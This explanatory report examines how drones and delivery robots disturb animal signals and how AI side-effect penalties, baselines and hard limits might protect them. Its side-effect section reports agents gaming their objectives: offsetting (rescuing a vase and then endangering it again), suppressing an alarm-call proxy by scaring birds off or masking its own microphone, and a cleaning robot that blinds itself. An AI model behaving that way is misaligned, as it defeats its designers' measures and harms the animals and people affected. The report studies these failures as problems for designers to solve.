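The company also presented it as a benefit that the expedition team could film the gibbons from about 20 metres closer. Moving closer would also make the team's own noise louder to the gibbons, by about 3.5 dB if the team moved from 60 metres away to 40, for example.

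Gibbons would suit a proper test because they sing loudly and often. UC Davis' *Love Songs Lead Scientists to New Populations of Skywalker Gibbons in Myanmar* describes pairs of a related species singing to each other every morning. Conservation International's *Scientists recorded hundreds of gibbon songs* reports that researchers in Cambodia made the recordings to establish a baseline for tracking changes in the population. Researchers could have used recorders in the Ailao forest to count songs on days with no visitors, days with people alone and days with people and the robot. The difference between the last two counts would be the best estimate of the robot's own effect.

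People may consider a robot successful even when animals visibly react to it. The Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2025) described a robot disguised as a Tibetan antelope walking up to a herd in the Hoh Xil region. The antelopes stopped grazing, raised their heads and looked at it. The newspaper attributed this to curiosity and wrote that the robot had successfully joined the herd. On the scale that Afridi and colleagues used for zebras, the same behaviour would score 1 or 2 out of 5, depending on how long it lasted. The reaction is mild, but it interrupts feeding, and the antelopes would lose more feeding time if the robot came every day.

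### Which encounters people report

Most of these accounts exist because someone noticed an encounter and thought it worth sharing, which favours dramatic encounters. The videos in the Sydney review include "Animals Destroying Drones Caught On Camera" and "Delivery Robot scares dog", and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that such material may be skewed towards unusual events.

Online videos can greatly overrepresent dramatic reactions. Suppose 10,000 dogs meet a delivery robot and 5% of them react dramatically. If people post one in 50 of the dramatic encounters and one in 1,000 of the uneventful ones, there will be about 10 videos of each kind. About half the videos would then show a dramatic reaction, although only 5% of the dogs had one. Videos can show that eagles sometimes attack drones, but they can't show how often this happens.

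Research that draws on videos can have the same problem. One of the nine empirical studies combined scientific papers with material from YouTube and other sites, and found that more than a quarter of the species that drones disturbed were in a threatened category. This might be because threatened species are especially sensitive, or because drone pilots prefer to film rare animals and biologists prefer to study them.

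Pets are overrepresented because a dog on a pavement usually has an owner beside it who knows how it normally behaves and can film it, whereas a frog in the verge does not. Pets are also used to people and traffic, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how wild animals on the same route react.

Tran and colleagues left out videos that companies had produced, which makes sense for promotional clips. But a complete set of recordings from a delivery fleet's own cameras would be far more useful than clips that people chose to post, because it would include uneventful encounters too. It would still miss most animals that stayed out of sight.

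Disrupted communication is the effect least likely to be reported, because a passer-by sees nothing to film when a bird stops singing or a female frog never hears a male's call. The Gettysburg researchers could detect the drop in yellow warbler song only because their recorders were running before the drone arrived. A phone video of the flight alone would have included no earlier song for comparison.

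## Why general penalties for side effects can miss animal signals

If a delivery robot's software rewards only quick deliveries, nothing in it steers the robot around a wood full of singing birds. If the robot silences them, AI researchers would call that a side effect, meaning a change that a system causes but its task doesn't require. No designer could list every signal of every species along a route, so a single penalty covering all kinds of side effects would be useful. Researchers have proposed several such penalties, but whether they would count a silenced bird depends on what the robot's software represents and what it compares the world with.

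### When the objective covers only the task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box and a vase stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room may contain many other things the robot could damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings gives no weight to the rest, so the robot can cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task.

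Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. Natural selection, rather than human preference, shaped the dawn chorus, but a random disturbance is still more likely to spoil a working signal than to improve it.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) trace side effects to models that leave out parts of the environment. They consider such omissions inevitable in complex settings. A delivery robot's model needs to include kerbs and pedestrians, but the robot can make deliveries without a model of birdsong.

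Tests suggest that capable robots still have this problem. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated household objects a "health" score that drops whenever a robot damages them. GR00T, an NVIDIA model that controls robots from images and instructions, opened a microwave door in 92% of trials but did so without damage in only 4%. On a real robot arm, leaving damaging examples out of the training data cut unsafe behaviour from 75% of trials to 15%, with no loss of task success.

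In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI models control robot arms and gave them requests that sounded harmless but were hazardous in the given scene. Between 71% and 100% of these tasks ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and its settings. No model declined or asked first. On a real arm, one model carried a cup of water over a bare memory module. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when a change of layout made a previously safe action harmful, robot models mostly repeated it anyway.

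Robot safety tests remain concentrated in simulated households, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The OopsieVerse tests track mechanical, heat and liquid damage, so a silenced bird would not lower any health score. *LEASH* (2026), another set of robot tests, says that not every hazard can be defined in advance, so a person reviews every run. A reviewer can catch a dropped cup but could easily fail to notice that a bird had stopped singing.

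### Two general penalties

A general penalty is meant to work without a list of hazards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, as the software represents it, aₜ is the robot's action, and r is the task reward. The penalty d measures how far the next state, sₜ₊₁, is from a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁, and β sets the weight of that distance. With a suitable β, a robot will go round a vase rather than break it but will still break eggs to make an omelette. The task reward has to stay in the formula, because a delivery robot trained on the penalty alone might never leave its depot. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero, which the paper calls the "inaction trap".

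Krakovna and colleagues propose a distance called relative reachability:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; y) measures how easily the robot can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N].

N is the number of steps the robot takes to reach the state under a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. E averages over chance events, and max_π selects the best policy. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99 and a state is ten steps away, R is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If γ is exactly 1, delay does not lower R. R is then the probability of ever reaching the state, and the penalty covers only irreversible changes.

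Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which protects the robot's ability to pursue other goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Each i is an auxiliary goal that the designer supplies. Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward the robot could receive for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ plays the same role as β. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

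The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five prevented a side effect in a small grid world. Both methods have been tested mainly in such worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical in more complex environments.

### A robot and a dawn chorus

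In an invented example, a robot can deliver a parcel in 20 minutes by driving through a wood, which makes the birds there stop singing for ten minutes. A longer route takes 26 minutes and disturbs no birds. The robot earns 100 points minus one per minute for the task, so the short route earns 80 and the long one 74. The robot will take the long route only if the penalty for the short one exceeds 6 points.

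| What the state includes, apart from the robot and parcel | γ | Total d for the short route | β needed for the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | No value is enough |
| Whether birds are singing | 1 | 0 | No value is enough |
| Whether birds are singing | 0.99 per minute | 0.27 | Over 22 |
| Singing, and one female's chance to mate | 1 | 0.67 | Over 9 |

In the first row, the software cannot represent the birds' silence. In the second row, it can represent the silence, but the penalty is zero because the birds will sing again, so every state that was reachable before is still reachable.

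Now suppose a female came to the wood to choose a mate and left during the silence. She doesn't come back when the song resumes. The software can register this loss only if it has a variable with three values: she can still mate, she has mated, or she has missed her chance. All three are reachable before the robot enters the wood, but only the last is reachable after she leaves. Two-thirds of the states have become unreachable, so d is 0.67.

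Discounting, as in the third row, penalizes even a temporary silence. At first the song is ten minutes away, so its reachability falls from 1 to 0.90, then recovers as the minutes pass. If the software averages the loss of reachability over two states, singing and silent, the penalty over the ten minutes totals 0.27. If it has a separate state for each minute of silence remaining, the average covers 11 states and the total falls to 0.05. Amodei and colleagues warned that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the software represents the world.

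Even a penalty that includes the mating variable may be too small to change the robot's route. If only one pass in ten makes a female miss her chance to mate, the expected penalty is a tenth as large, and β has to exceed 90 to keep the robot out of the wood. With a β of 10, the robot would drive through every day and prevent an average of three matings in 30 mornings.

Relative reachability also undercounts repeated losses. If each female has a separate variable, the first lost mating makes two-thirds of all states unreachable, but the second adds only another 22% and the third another 7%. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which could correct this if someone knew to value the matings.

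Whether attainable utility preservation penalizes a robot for silencing birds depends on the auxiliary goals. If those goals are to deliver other parcels and return to the charger, the silence affects neither. If the only auxiliary goal is instead to record birdsong, and driving through the wood cuts the song available that morning from 100 minutes to 90, PENALTY divided by SCALE is 0.1. The robot is penalized even though the birds start singing again, because it can't recover the lost recording time. But this requires the designer to have thought of birdsong, or a randomly chosen goal to happen to depend on it.

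In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object that both methods consider only the agent's own future abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add the expected rewards of others to the agent's reward, including rewards they receive while the agent is still working. This fits the chorus better, because ten minutes without song can harm the birds even if everything returns to normal afterward. But someone would have to estimate how much those minutes matter to a warbler, and the researchers tested their method only in a grid world.

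### Choosing the baseline

The size of a side effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose, in another invented case, that 30 birds are singing just before a delivery robot arrives at 5:00, and 12 are singing at 5:20. On similar mornings without a robot, 24 sing at 5:20. When a person delivers the parcel on foot, 15 do.

| Baseline | Birds singing in the baseline | Loss attributed to the robot |
|---|---|---|
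| The moment before arrival | 30 | 18 |
| No machine, at the same time of day | 24 | 12 |
| A person doing the job | 15 | 3 |

If the baseline is the moment before the robot arrives, the penalty includes six birds that would have stopped anyway. This baseline can also create an incentive for the robot to prevent natural changes. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it.

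Using a world without the machine as the baseline avoids that problem but can create another. A robot might, for example, earn a reward for carrying toads off a road. Cars would have killed the toads without the robot, so each toad it saves counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the toads back on the road. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and their agents did it by rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger.

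To prevent offsetting, both teams use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. But for a drone, "doing nothing" might mean continuing to hover, so the noise would be part of the baseline and the drone would not be penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty based on that outcome does not count coffee spilled along the way.

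A stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. By the time the female leaves the wood, stopping the robot would no longer keep her there, so the baseline also includes her departure. The remedy is to predict what would follow from each action and from doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. Predicting that a nest will fail weeks later would require a far longer forecast.

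When several machines operate together, the baseline for each one's penalty may include the noise of the others. If four identical drones drown out the natural background, removing one lowers the noise by only 10 log₁₀(4/3), or about 1.2 dB. Each drone therefore appears nearly harmless, even though together they mask the animal chorus. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses this kind of problem by calculating a joint penalty and dividing it among the robots according to their estimated contributions.

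A human baseline helps in deciding whether a robot should replace a person, as in the reef trial that compared two robots with divers. But it leaves out any harm that people already cause, and comparing single visits doesn't account for how often the person and the robot visit. If a person silences the birds for 15 minutes twice a month and a robot silences them for 10 minutes every day, the robot does less harm per visit but causes about ten times as much silence per month. For a penalty on the robot's total effect, the best of the three baselines is no machine at the same time of day and season.

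### When fewer alarm calls are a bad sign

A robot can't observe successful communication directly, so its penalty has to use a proxy measure. Alarm calls per minute look like a convenient one. Suppose that the robot's microphone picks up six a minute on its first visit and two on its tenth. There are several possible reasons:

| Reason for the fall | What else an observer might find |
|---|---|
| The birds are calmer | They keep feeding and singing |
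| The birds are afraid and keep quiet | They freeze or stay in cover |
| The birds have left | A count finds fewer of them |
| The robot's noise hides the calls | A recorder farther away still picks them up |

Under a penalty on alarm calls, the robot would score equally well in all four cases, though only the first is desirable. A system that learns from this penalty could do more harm, for example by making an early, noisy pass that drives birds out of the wood and so prevents later alarms. It could also run its motors faster, so that the noise keeps its own microphone from picking up the calls. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its vision.

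Penalizing lost song instead would miss disturbances that make birds sing more. The same kind of drone flight led yellow warblers to sing less and northern cardinals to sing more, possibly from agitation.

Distance is another common proxy for noise. *CineWild* (Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for wildlife-filming drones that uses distance this way. The controller doesn't model sound, so it treats a quiet drone and a loud one alike at 20 metres. The distances in the simulations were also only illustrative. The researchers set the zone of acoustic disturbance for a giraffe at 20 metres, although they cite field evidence that giraffes react to drones at horizontal distances under 100 metres.

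Instead of relying on a proxy chosen in advance, a robot can ask people which side effects matter. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that does this by seeking feedback in the situations where it would be most informative. This should work well for side effects like broken vases, but to answer questions about animal signals, a person would need to know what the woodland normally sounds like.

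### Penalties and hard limits

A designer can also set a hard limit, such as a minimum distance from an animal or a maximum number of minutes of lost song. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. Anyone can check the level a limit sets, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

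A penalty also lets the robot violate the requirement when it gains enough elsewhere. In the chorus example, a penalty of one point per minute of silence takes 10 points from the short route, which gains only 6 from the time it saves, so the robot avoids the wood. If the company later doubles the value of each minute of delivery time, the gain rises to 12 points and the robot drives through the wood. A limit of four minutes of silence would still keep it out.

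Sometimes no penalty weight gives the result the designer wants. Suppose there is a third route that takes 24.5 minutes and silences the birds for four, making it the fastest route that meets the four-minute limit. With a penalty of c points per minute of silence, it beats the short route only if c is above 0.75 and the long route only if c is below 0.375. No c meets both conditions, so the robot never chooses this route. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this can also happen in a simple mathematical problem.

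Penalties suit harms with no clear threshold better than limits do. Four minutes of silence is probably not much better than five, and for most species nobody knows where a limit should be. Krakovna and colleagues also consider limits too inflexible as a general rule against side effects, since a robot forbidden to do anything irreversible couldn't break eggs to make an omelette. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences.

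A limit alone does not reward a robot for doing better than the limit requires. In a test by Pueyo and colleagues with a simulated giraffe, a drone with only a hard minimum distance of 20 metres spent 91% of its time within a metre of that boundary. Their controller, which combined a hard limit at 5 metres with penalties that rose as the drone came closer than 20, spent 10% of its time in that band and stayed farther away on average. It also penalised abrupt movements, so the graded distance penalty may not explain the whole difference.

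Limits can also be impossible to meet. The simulated drones started inside the 20-metre zone, and the one with only a hard limit filmed poorly until it left the zone. In the field, an animal can walk up to a drone or go undetected. *ConservationBots* (2023) describes a wildlife-tracking drone that accounts for uncertainty in animals' locations by limiting the probability that an animal is within a minimum distance.

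Designers who use both have to decide which comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* puts the limit on harm first and lets the agent pursue its task within that limit. It also describes an earlier method that puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without exceeding an allowed loss of performance. In the original chorus example, the long route reduces the task reward by 7.5%, so under the earlier method a robot with an allowed loss of 10% would go round the wood, but one with an allowed loss of 5% would drive through, however many birds were singing.

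## Writing animal signals into a robot's operating rules

Penalties and hard limits both depend on someone stating which signals matter, where and when. A designer could write this specification as a table with one row for each combination of species, season and hour. Before each trip, the robot's planning software or the person approving the route would look up the rows that apply.

### What a row would contain

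The table below explains each field and fills in one example row, for a small drone that maps vegetation over hedgerows where songbirds are breeding. Nobody has tested the example as guidance.

| Field | What it records | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Species | The animals that use the signal | Yellow warblers and neighbouring songbirds |
| Season and hour | When the signal matters most | Breeding season, from first light to three hours after sunrise |
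| Channel | Frequency band, wavelength or movement | Sound from 2 to 8 kilohertz |
| Role | What the signal does | Attracts mates, defends territories, warns of predators |
| Emissions and movements to avoid | What could mask, distract or mislead | Any noise in that band that isn't at least 6 dB below the natural background; hovering; descending over birds; a hawk-like outline |
| Approach limit | How close the machine may come, and when | No flights in the listed hours; at other times, 80 metres above the hedges, with take-off at least 100 metres from nests |
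| Monitoring | What to measure | Songs and alarm calls, on ground recorders that run before, during and after each flight |
| Withdrawal | When to leave | When song detections over three minutes fall to half their usual number, or alarm calls double |

A signal's role affects how strict the other entries need to be. A male warbler repeats his song all morning, so a short interruption may do him little harm, but an alarm call has to be heard the first time.

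The noise entry comes from the range formula. A machine that stays 6 dB below the background raises the total noise by about 1 dB, which leaves a song 89% of its range. The Mavic Pro in the earlier example produces about 32 dB at 80 metres, according to its manufacturer's rating. It would meet the limit against a background of 31.7 dB in the song's band only if no more than a quarter of its sound power fell in that band. Someone would have to measure that share on the actual drone.

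The approach limit has the weakest support of any entry. In their 2025 review, Afridi and colleagues recommend at least 80 metres above breeding birds in one passage and more than 50 metres in another. The Gettysburg warblers sang less under a drone at 48 metres, and the team did not test greater heights. For other animals, the limit could come from other measurements, such as the hiding curve for reef fish.

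The withdrawal rule has to allow for chance. Before the Gettysburg flights, a typical warbler sang in 40% of minutes, so ten warblers would average 12 detections in three minutes. If the birds sang independently, the count would fall by at least half, to six or fewer, about 2% of the time with no drone present. Over a single minute, a drop that large would happen by chance about 17% of the time, which would cause too many false alarms. But the three-minute rule would also miss real effects. During the Gettysburg hover, ten warblers would have averaged about 6.5 detections in three minutes, so the rule would have triggered a withdrawal only about half the time, and only as the hover ended.

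Drone teams could add rows like this to software they already use. *WildDrone* (Lundquist, Afridi and colleagues, 2026) describes an EU-funded research network that develops autonomous drones for conservation. One of its tools, WildProcedures, generates checklists for each mission's goals and constraints. The network tested it for flight safety in Kenya, but a similar tool could add the approach limit and withdrawal rule for the species and time of day to the checklist.

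### Start with the place and the hour

Operators should prevent disruption in this order:

1. Avoid the place or hour.
2. Keep a distance.
3. Reduce or shift emissions.
4. Respond to animals in real time.

The order matters because a drone that stays away at dawn cannot mask the songs of birds singing then, or distract or mislead them, whatever their hearing or temperament. Distance makes a machine harder to hear and see. Quieter rotors reduce only the noise, and a real-time response begins only after an animal has reacted.

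Afridi and colleagues advise avoiding flights at dawn and dusk, when many animals are most active, and keeping most sessions to 10 or 15 minutes. *Ecological Exposure History Shapes Giraffe Vigilance Responses to Anthropogenic Noise* suggests low-noise zones around feeding areas, travel corridors and nursery sites. To protect signalling, planners would extend these zones to places where animals gather to court, such as frog ponds, fish spawning grounds and prairie chicken display grounds.

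It often costs a delivery company less to change a robot's schedule than its route. A robot that crosses a wood at nine in the morning instead of five drives the same distance and avoids most of the dawn chorus. This works only if the parcel can wait, which is a reason to record the sensitive hours before the company promises delivery times.

### Distances around nesting colonies

*Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (Velilla, Hijner and colleagues, 2025) recommends how far to keep drones from each of seven species. In May and June 2021, the researchers flew two drones, weighing about 0.6 and 4 kilograms, towards ten colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea at heights of 5 to 50 metres. They counted a colony as disturbed when more than 10% of its birds were in the air. They chose that threshold after watching undisturbed colonies for four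 to eight hours, during which, on average, between 1.1% and 8.8% of the birds were flying at any moment.

The drones disturbed the birds on 111 of 1,492 flights, or 7.4%. (The totals seem to count some flights over mixed colonies once for each species.)

| Species | Farthest recorded reaction, in a straight line | Recommended horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Common tern | 173 m | 170 m |
| Sandwich tern | 158 m | 160 m |
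| Black-headed gull | 126 m | 110 m |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 67 m | 50 m |
| Great cormorant | 6 m (one event) | 50 m |
| Eurasian spoonbill | No reaction | 50 m |

The researchers also recommend a height of at least 50 metres for every species. A drone 50 metres up and x metres to the side is √(x² + 50²) metres from the edge of the colony. For black-headed gulls, the recommended position is therefore 121 metres away, slightly closer than the farthest distance at which the gulls reacted. A drone 120 metres to the side would be 130 metres away. All the other recommended positions are beyond the farthest reaction.

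Most reactions happened at much shorter distances than these limits. Common terns took off at 68 metres on average and black-headed gulls at 26 metres. The limits therefore protect the birds when they are most easily disturbed, which is sensible because a single mass take-off can leave eggs exposed.

For a mixed colony, Velilla and colleagues advise keeping to the distance for the most sensitive species. They also pass on advice from other work, including taking off more than 200 metres away and flying in parallel lines, as if mowing a lawn. Operators should look out for oystercatchers, avocets and curlews, whose alarm may spread to the nesting birds. If more than 10% of the birds take off, the pilot should end the flight and let the colony recover.

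These distances measure when birds flee, not when they stop hearing each other. Velilla and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to songbirds or solitary nesters, so the illustrative row doesn't use those results. They found no significant difference between the two drones, though one weighed about six times as much as the other, so a rule based only on weight could be misleading.

### Redesigning the rotors

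WildDrone's engineers are trying to change how drones sound as well as make them quieter. Lundquist and colleagues describe changing the size, number, shape, tips and trailing edges of the propeller blades, and possibly adding sound-absorbing material. The team compares each drone's noise with animals' audiograms to find the frequencies most likely to cause a reaction, and tests how captive animals respond. The paper does not report how much quieter the new designs are.

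Based on the network's zebra trial, Afridi and colleagues recommend cutting drone noise between 200 and 800 hertz, which large mammals hear well. Their drones produced strong tones below 400 hertz while hovering, and more of the noise shifted to 400 to 800 hertz in forward flight, so a pilot can change the pitch slightly by moving. The researchers also suggest lengthening the drone's arms to keep the rotors from interfering with each other, and retuning the electronics that control the motors' speed.

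For songbirds, drones need to be quieter at higher frequencies than for zebras. *Drone noise reduction using serration–finlet blade design* reports tests of a quadcopter whose blades had saw-toothed trailing edges, with or without small fins. All the modified blades reduced middle- and high-frequency noise in hover and forward flight, and teeth and fins together worked best. This should help songbirds more than zebras if the reduction falls within the birds' song band.

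Larger reductions may be possible. RMIT University's *Successful trials show way forward to making quieter drone propellers* reports that a team used machine learning to design propellers about 15 dB quieter than commercial ones. If the drone in the earlier worked example were 15 dB quieter in the song's frequency band, the song would carry 96 metres instead of 50. But the team measured the propellers in an echo-free chamber, and a whole drone flying in wind may not be quieter by as much.

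Companies usually design drones' sound for human listeners. DroneXL's *How do Zipline's Silent Propellers Work* (2023) describes the delivery company Zipline's propellers, whose unevenly spaced blades spread the same sound energy over a wider range of frequencies, including lower ones that people hear less well. Zipline also changes how its aircraft sound by using software to adjust how they divide thrust between propulsion systems. Songbirds might benefit from the shift toward lower frequencies, which they hear poorly, but a drone that seems quieter to a customer could be louder to elephants, which hear those frequencies well.

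Lundquist and colleagues object on ethical grounds to completely silent drones, which could make spying and other misuse easier. Silence can also cause problems for animals, as near-silent cars do for guide dogs.

### Responding to animals during a flight

In their review, Afridi and colleagues advise drone pilots to start at about 80 metres and descend in stages, only as far as the animals tolerate. If the animals become more watchful or move away, the pilot should climb or suspend the flight.

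An autonomous drone would have to recognise those reactions itself, and quickly. At 5 metres per second, the speed Velilla and colleagues used, a drone that takes ten seconds to recognise that terns are taking off will fly 50 metres closer in that time. The review reports that waterfowl react more often when a drone banks, takes off or lands near them, perhaps because these movements resemble a swooping hawk, so backing away smoothly may be better than turning sharply. Climbing away could also make the drone briefly louder, because it takes extra thrust.

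WildDrone researchers have taken a step towards planning around animals' reactions by writing an objective for a group of drones that combines viewing angle, image resolution and disturbance to the animals. A program then searches for the best positions. *Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones* (2021) proposes a measure of visual disturbance that could serve a similar purpose. Such an objective allows a better picture to outweigh some disturbance, so the approach limit should remain a hard limit.

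The group of drones flew 12 missions in six days at Ol Pejeta in Kenya. Lundquist and colleagues report that the drones needed to respond better to moving animals and still relied partly on people to detect them. For now, real-time response is a backup for the other three measures.

### A delivery robot that copied a dog's approach

Dogs often approach each other along a curve to ease tension, whereas a head-on approach can be a threat. Zhang and Smith tested whether a robot could pass a dog without upsetting it by following a similar curve. Their 2026 pilot involved one dog, an 11-month-old shepherd mix who already froze, barked or retreated when she met delivery robots.

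The researchers tested a wheeled robot in the dog's home. It was 25 centimetres long and moved at 30 centimetres per second. They let her get used to it while it stood still, then estimated her alert distance, the distance at which she first visibly reacted as it approached. In the first session, she retreated when it was 96 centimetres away, which the researchers put down to novelty. In the second session, she stood up and stared at it from about 60 centimetres, and the third session confirmed that distance.

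On the straight path, the robot drove 4 metres past her without turning. On the other path, it began to curve away when it was 60 centimetres from her. Its control software accepted only a direction and a duration, so Zhang and Smith approximated the curve with three straight pieces, each

2 × 60 × sin 15° ≈ 31 centimetres long.

The robot stopped and turned on the spot four times, by 75, 30, 30 and 15 degrees. At its calibrated speeds, turning took about 1.7 of the manoeuvre's 4.8 seconds.

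| Trial | Path | The dog's reaction | Time until she took a treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Stared, froze, retreated, then followed the robot | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Curved | Stared, froze, ran away | 37 seconds |
| 3 | Straight | Stared | 12 seconds |
| 4 | Curved | Stared, froze, retreated | 22 seconds |
| 5 | Straight | Stared briefly | None |
| 6 | Curved | Stared briefly | None |

The curved path caused the animal more acute stress than the straight one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. She ran away only in trial 2, and she never investigated the robot after the curved runs. By the last two trials, she had got used to both paths.

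Zhang and Smith blame the stopping and turning. They draw on work by the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues, who call movement predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if an observer can work out the goal from the movement. The straight path became predictable with repetition. The broken curve was neither predictable nor legible, and the dog may have seen only a series of sudden movements.

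The explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't confirm it. The curved run lasted longer, 15.6 seconds versus 13.3, which gave her more time to become alarmed. The curved run also came second in each pair, so the straight run may have already put her on edge, although getting used to the robot should have had the opposite effect. One person took notes in real time, without video. Most importantly, the pilot didn't include a smooth curve, so the result doesn't show that curved paths upset dogs.

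The turn may also have come too late. The dog has already reacted by the alert distance, so a manoeuvre meant to reassure her should start farther away. The test robot would have taken two seconds to cover 60 centimetres, but a real delivery robot, travelling at 3 to 5 miles per hour, would take less than half a second. Real robots are also bigger, and this dog's reactions to them typically lasted a minute or more, compared with a few seconds in the pilot.

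The test robot roughly reproduced the form of a dog's approach but not its timing, because it kept stopping. An imperfect copy can be worse than none, because it may add sudden changes without conveying anything. Designers who want to borrow an animal signal should first check that the machine can perform all of it, then compare the signal with the machine's ordinary behaviour. If the machine can't perform it, passing steadily and leaving more room is safer.

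### Whether machines should imitate animals

In their review, Afridi and colleagues recommend drones that copy natural forms, such as birds or insects, so that animals find them less threatening. If this worked, researchers could watch animals from a shorter distance and disturb them less. Researchers tested the same idea on reef fish with the turtle-shaped robot and found no clear benefit.

Imitation can also frighten animals. The same review reports that elephants move away from drones because the rotors sound like a swarm of bees. A shape that calms one species can alarm another. A drone disguised as a gull might not bother gulls but could frighten terns, because gulls eat their eggs and chicks.

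Even a convincing imitation can do harm if it makes a signal less reliable. Suppose a bird loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing from an alarm and 20 by ignoring a real hawk. Fleeing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 20 is true. If hawks attack once a day, ignoring alarms becomes the better choice when there are more than 19 false alarms a day. A single survey flight would cause far fewer, but a busy delivery route might cause that many if every drone set off an alarm. Real birds may learn to tell a drone from a hawk long before that point, or they may keep fleeing and lose feeding time.

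Calming signals, such as a curved approach, could lose their value in a similar way. If robots regularly approached dogs in a curve and then bumped into them, dogs might trust that approach less, perhaps even from other dogs, though nobody has tested this.

Removing threatening features from a robot is safer than adding friendly ones. A designer can avoid hawk-like wings, steep descents and sudden starts without knowing how any species signals friendliness. If this doesn't calm the animals, the robot is no more misleading than before. Adding a friendly signal requires much stronger evidence, including tests on the other species that will see or hear it.

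### When nobody knows the signals

An obvious objection to the specification is that biologists know too few of animals' many conventions to complete it. A table covering 50 species in one wood, for every hour of the day in each of four seasons, would need 4,800 rows, and nobody has the data for most of them. Even a complete table might not apply at another site, where the animals may have had different experiences. Giraffes' reactions to noise, for example, depend on what they have heard before.

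An operator can set emission limits with much less knowledge. If a machine stays 6 dB below the natural background in every frequency band, the range formula predicts that any species' call will keep at least 89% of its range. The operator has to measure the machine and the site but doesn't need an audiogram or a recording of the call. Other cautious defaults, such as fewer or shorter visits, dimmer lamps and more distance, work the same way.

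This reply is strong for masking but weaker for distraction and fear, which the range formula leaves out. The limit can also be hard to meet. If all the Mavic Pro's noise fell in one band with a background of 31.7 dB, the drone would have to stay about 160 metres away, which is more than the 120-metre maximum height the EU allows for low-risk drone flights. With propellers 15 dB quieter, about 30 metres would be enough.

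Defaults are also safest when they reduce a stimulus (dimming a lamp) rather than replace it with another (changing the lamp's colour). Reducing a stimulus can backfire too, as with near-silent cars, but probably does so less often.

Operators can then relax the defaults when they know more about the animals. An operator who knows nothing about a colony could use the common tern's 170-metre limit, which closes off more than 11 times as much area around a single point as a 50-metre limit. An operator who knows that the colony contains only cormorants or spoonbills can use 50 metres and, according to Velilla and colleagues, fly as low as 10 metres above the birds if necessary. The specification can therefore start with one cautious row for all animals and add detail where someone has a reason to study them.

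### When species need different things

A change that protects one species can harm another:

| Change | May help | May harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-pitched rotors | Songbirds | Elephants and zebras |
| Flying at night instead of dawn | Songbirds | Bats, fireflies and wombats |
| Amber lamps instead of white | *Aquatica ficta* fireflies | *Photinus obscurellus* fireflies |
| Flying higher | Animals on the ground | Bats and birds in the air |

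The table includes southern hairy-nosed wombats because they retreated more strongly from drones at night than by day, according to Afridi and colleagues' review.

Many of these conflicts disappear if the operator reduces the total disturbance instead of moving it. Cancelling unnecessary flights helps every species in the table, and so does making the rotors quieter at all frequencies. The operator may also find an hour that suits both groups of animals, such as midday in a wood with songbirds at dawn and bats at night.

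A flight height that zebras tolerate may be too low for a mixed herd, because fleeing gazelles can make the zebras flee too, as happened in the Kenyan trial. As with mixed colonies, the limit should be based on the most sensitive species present.

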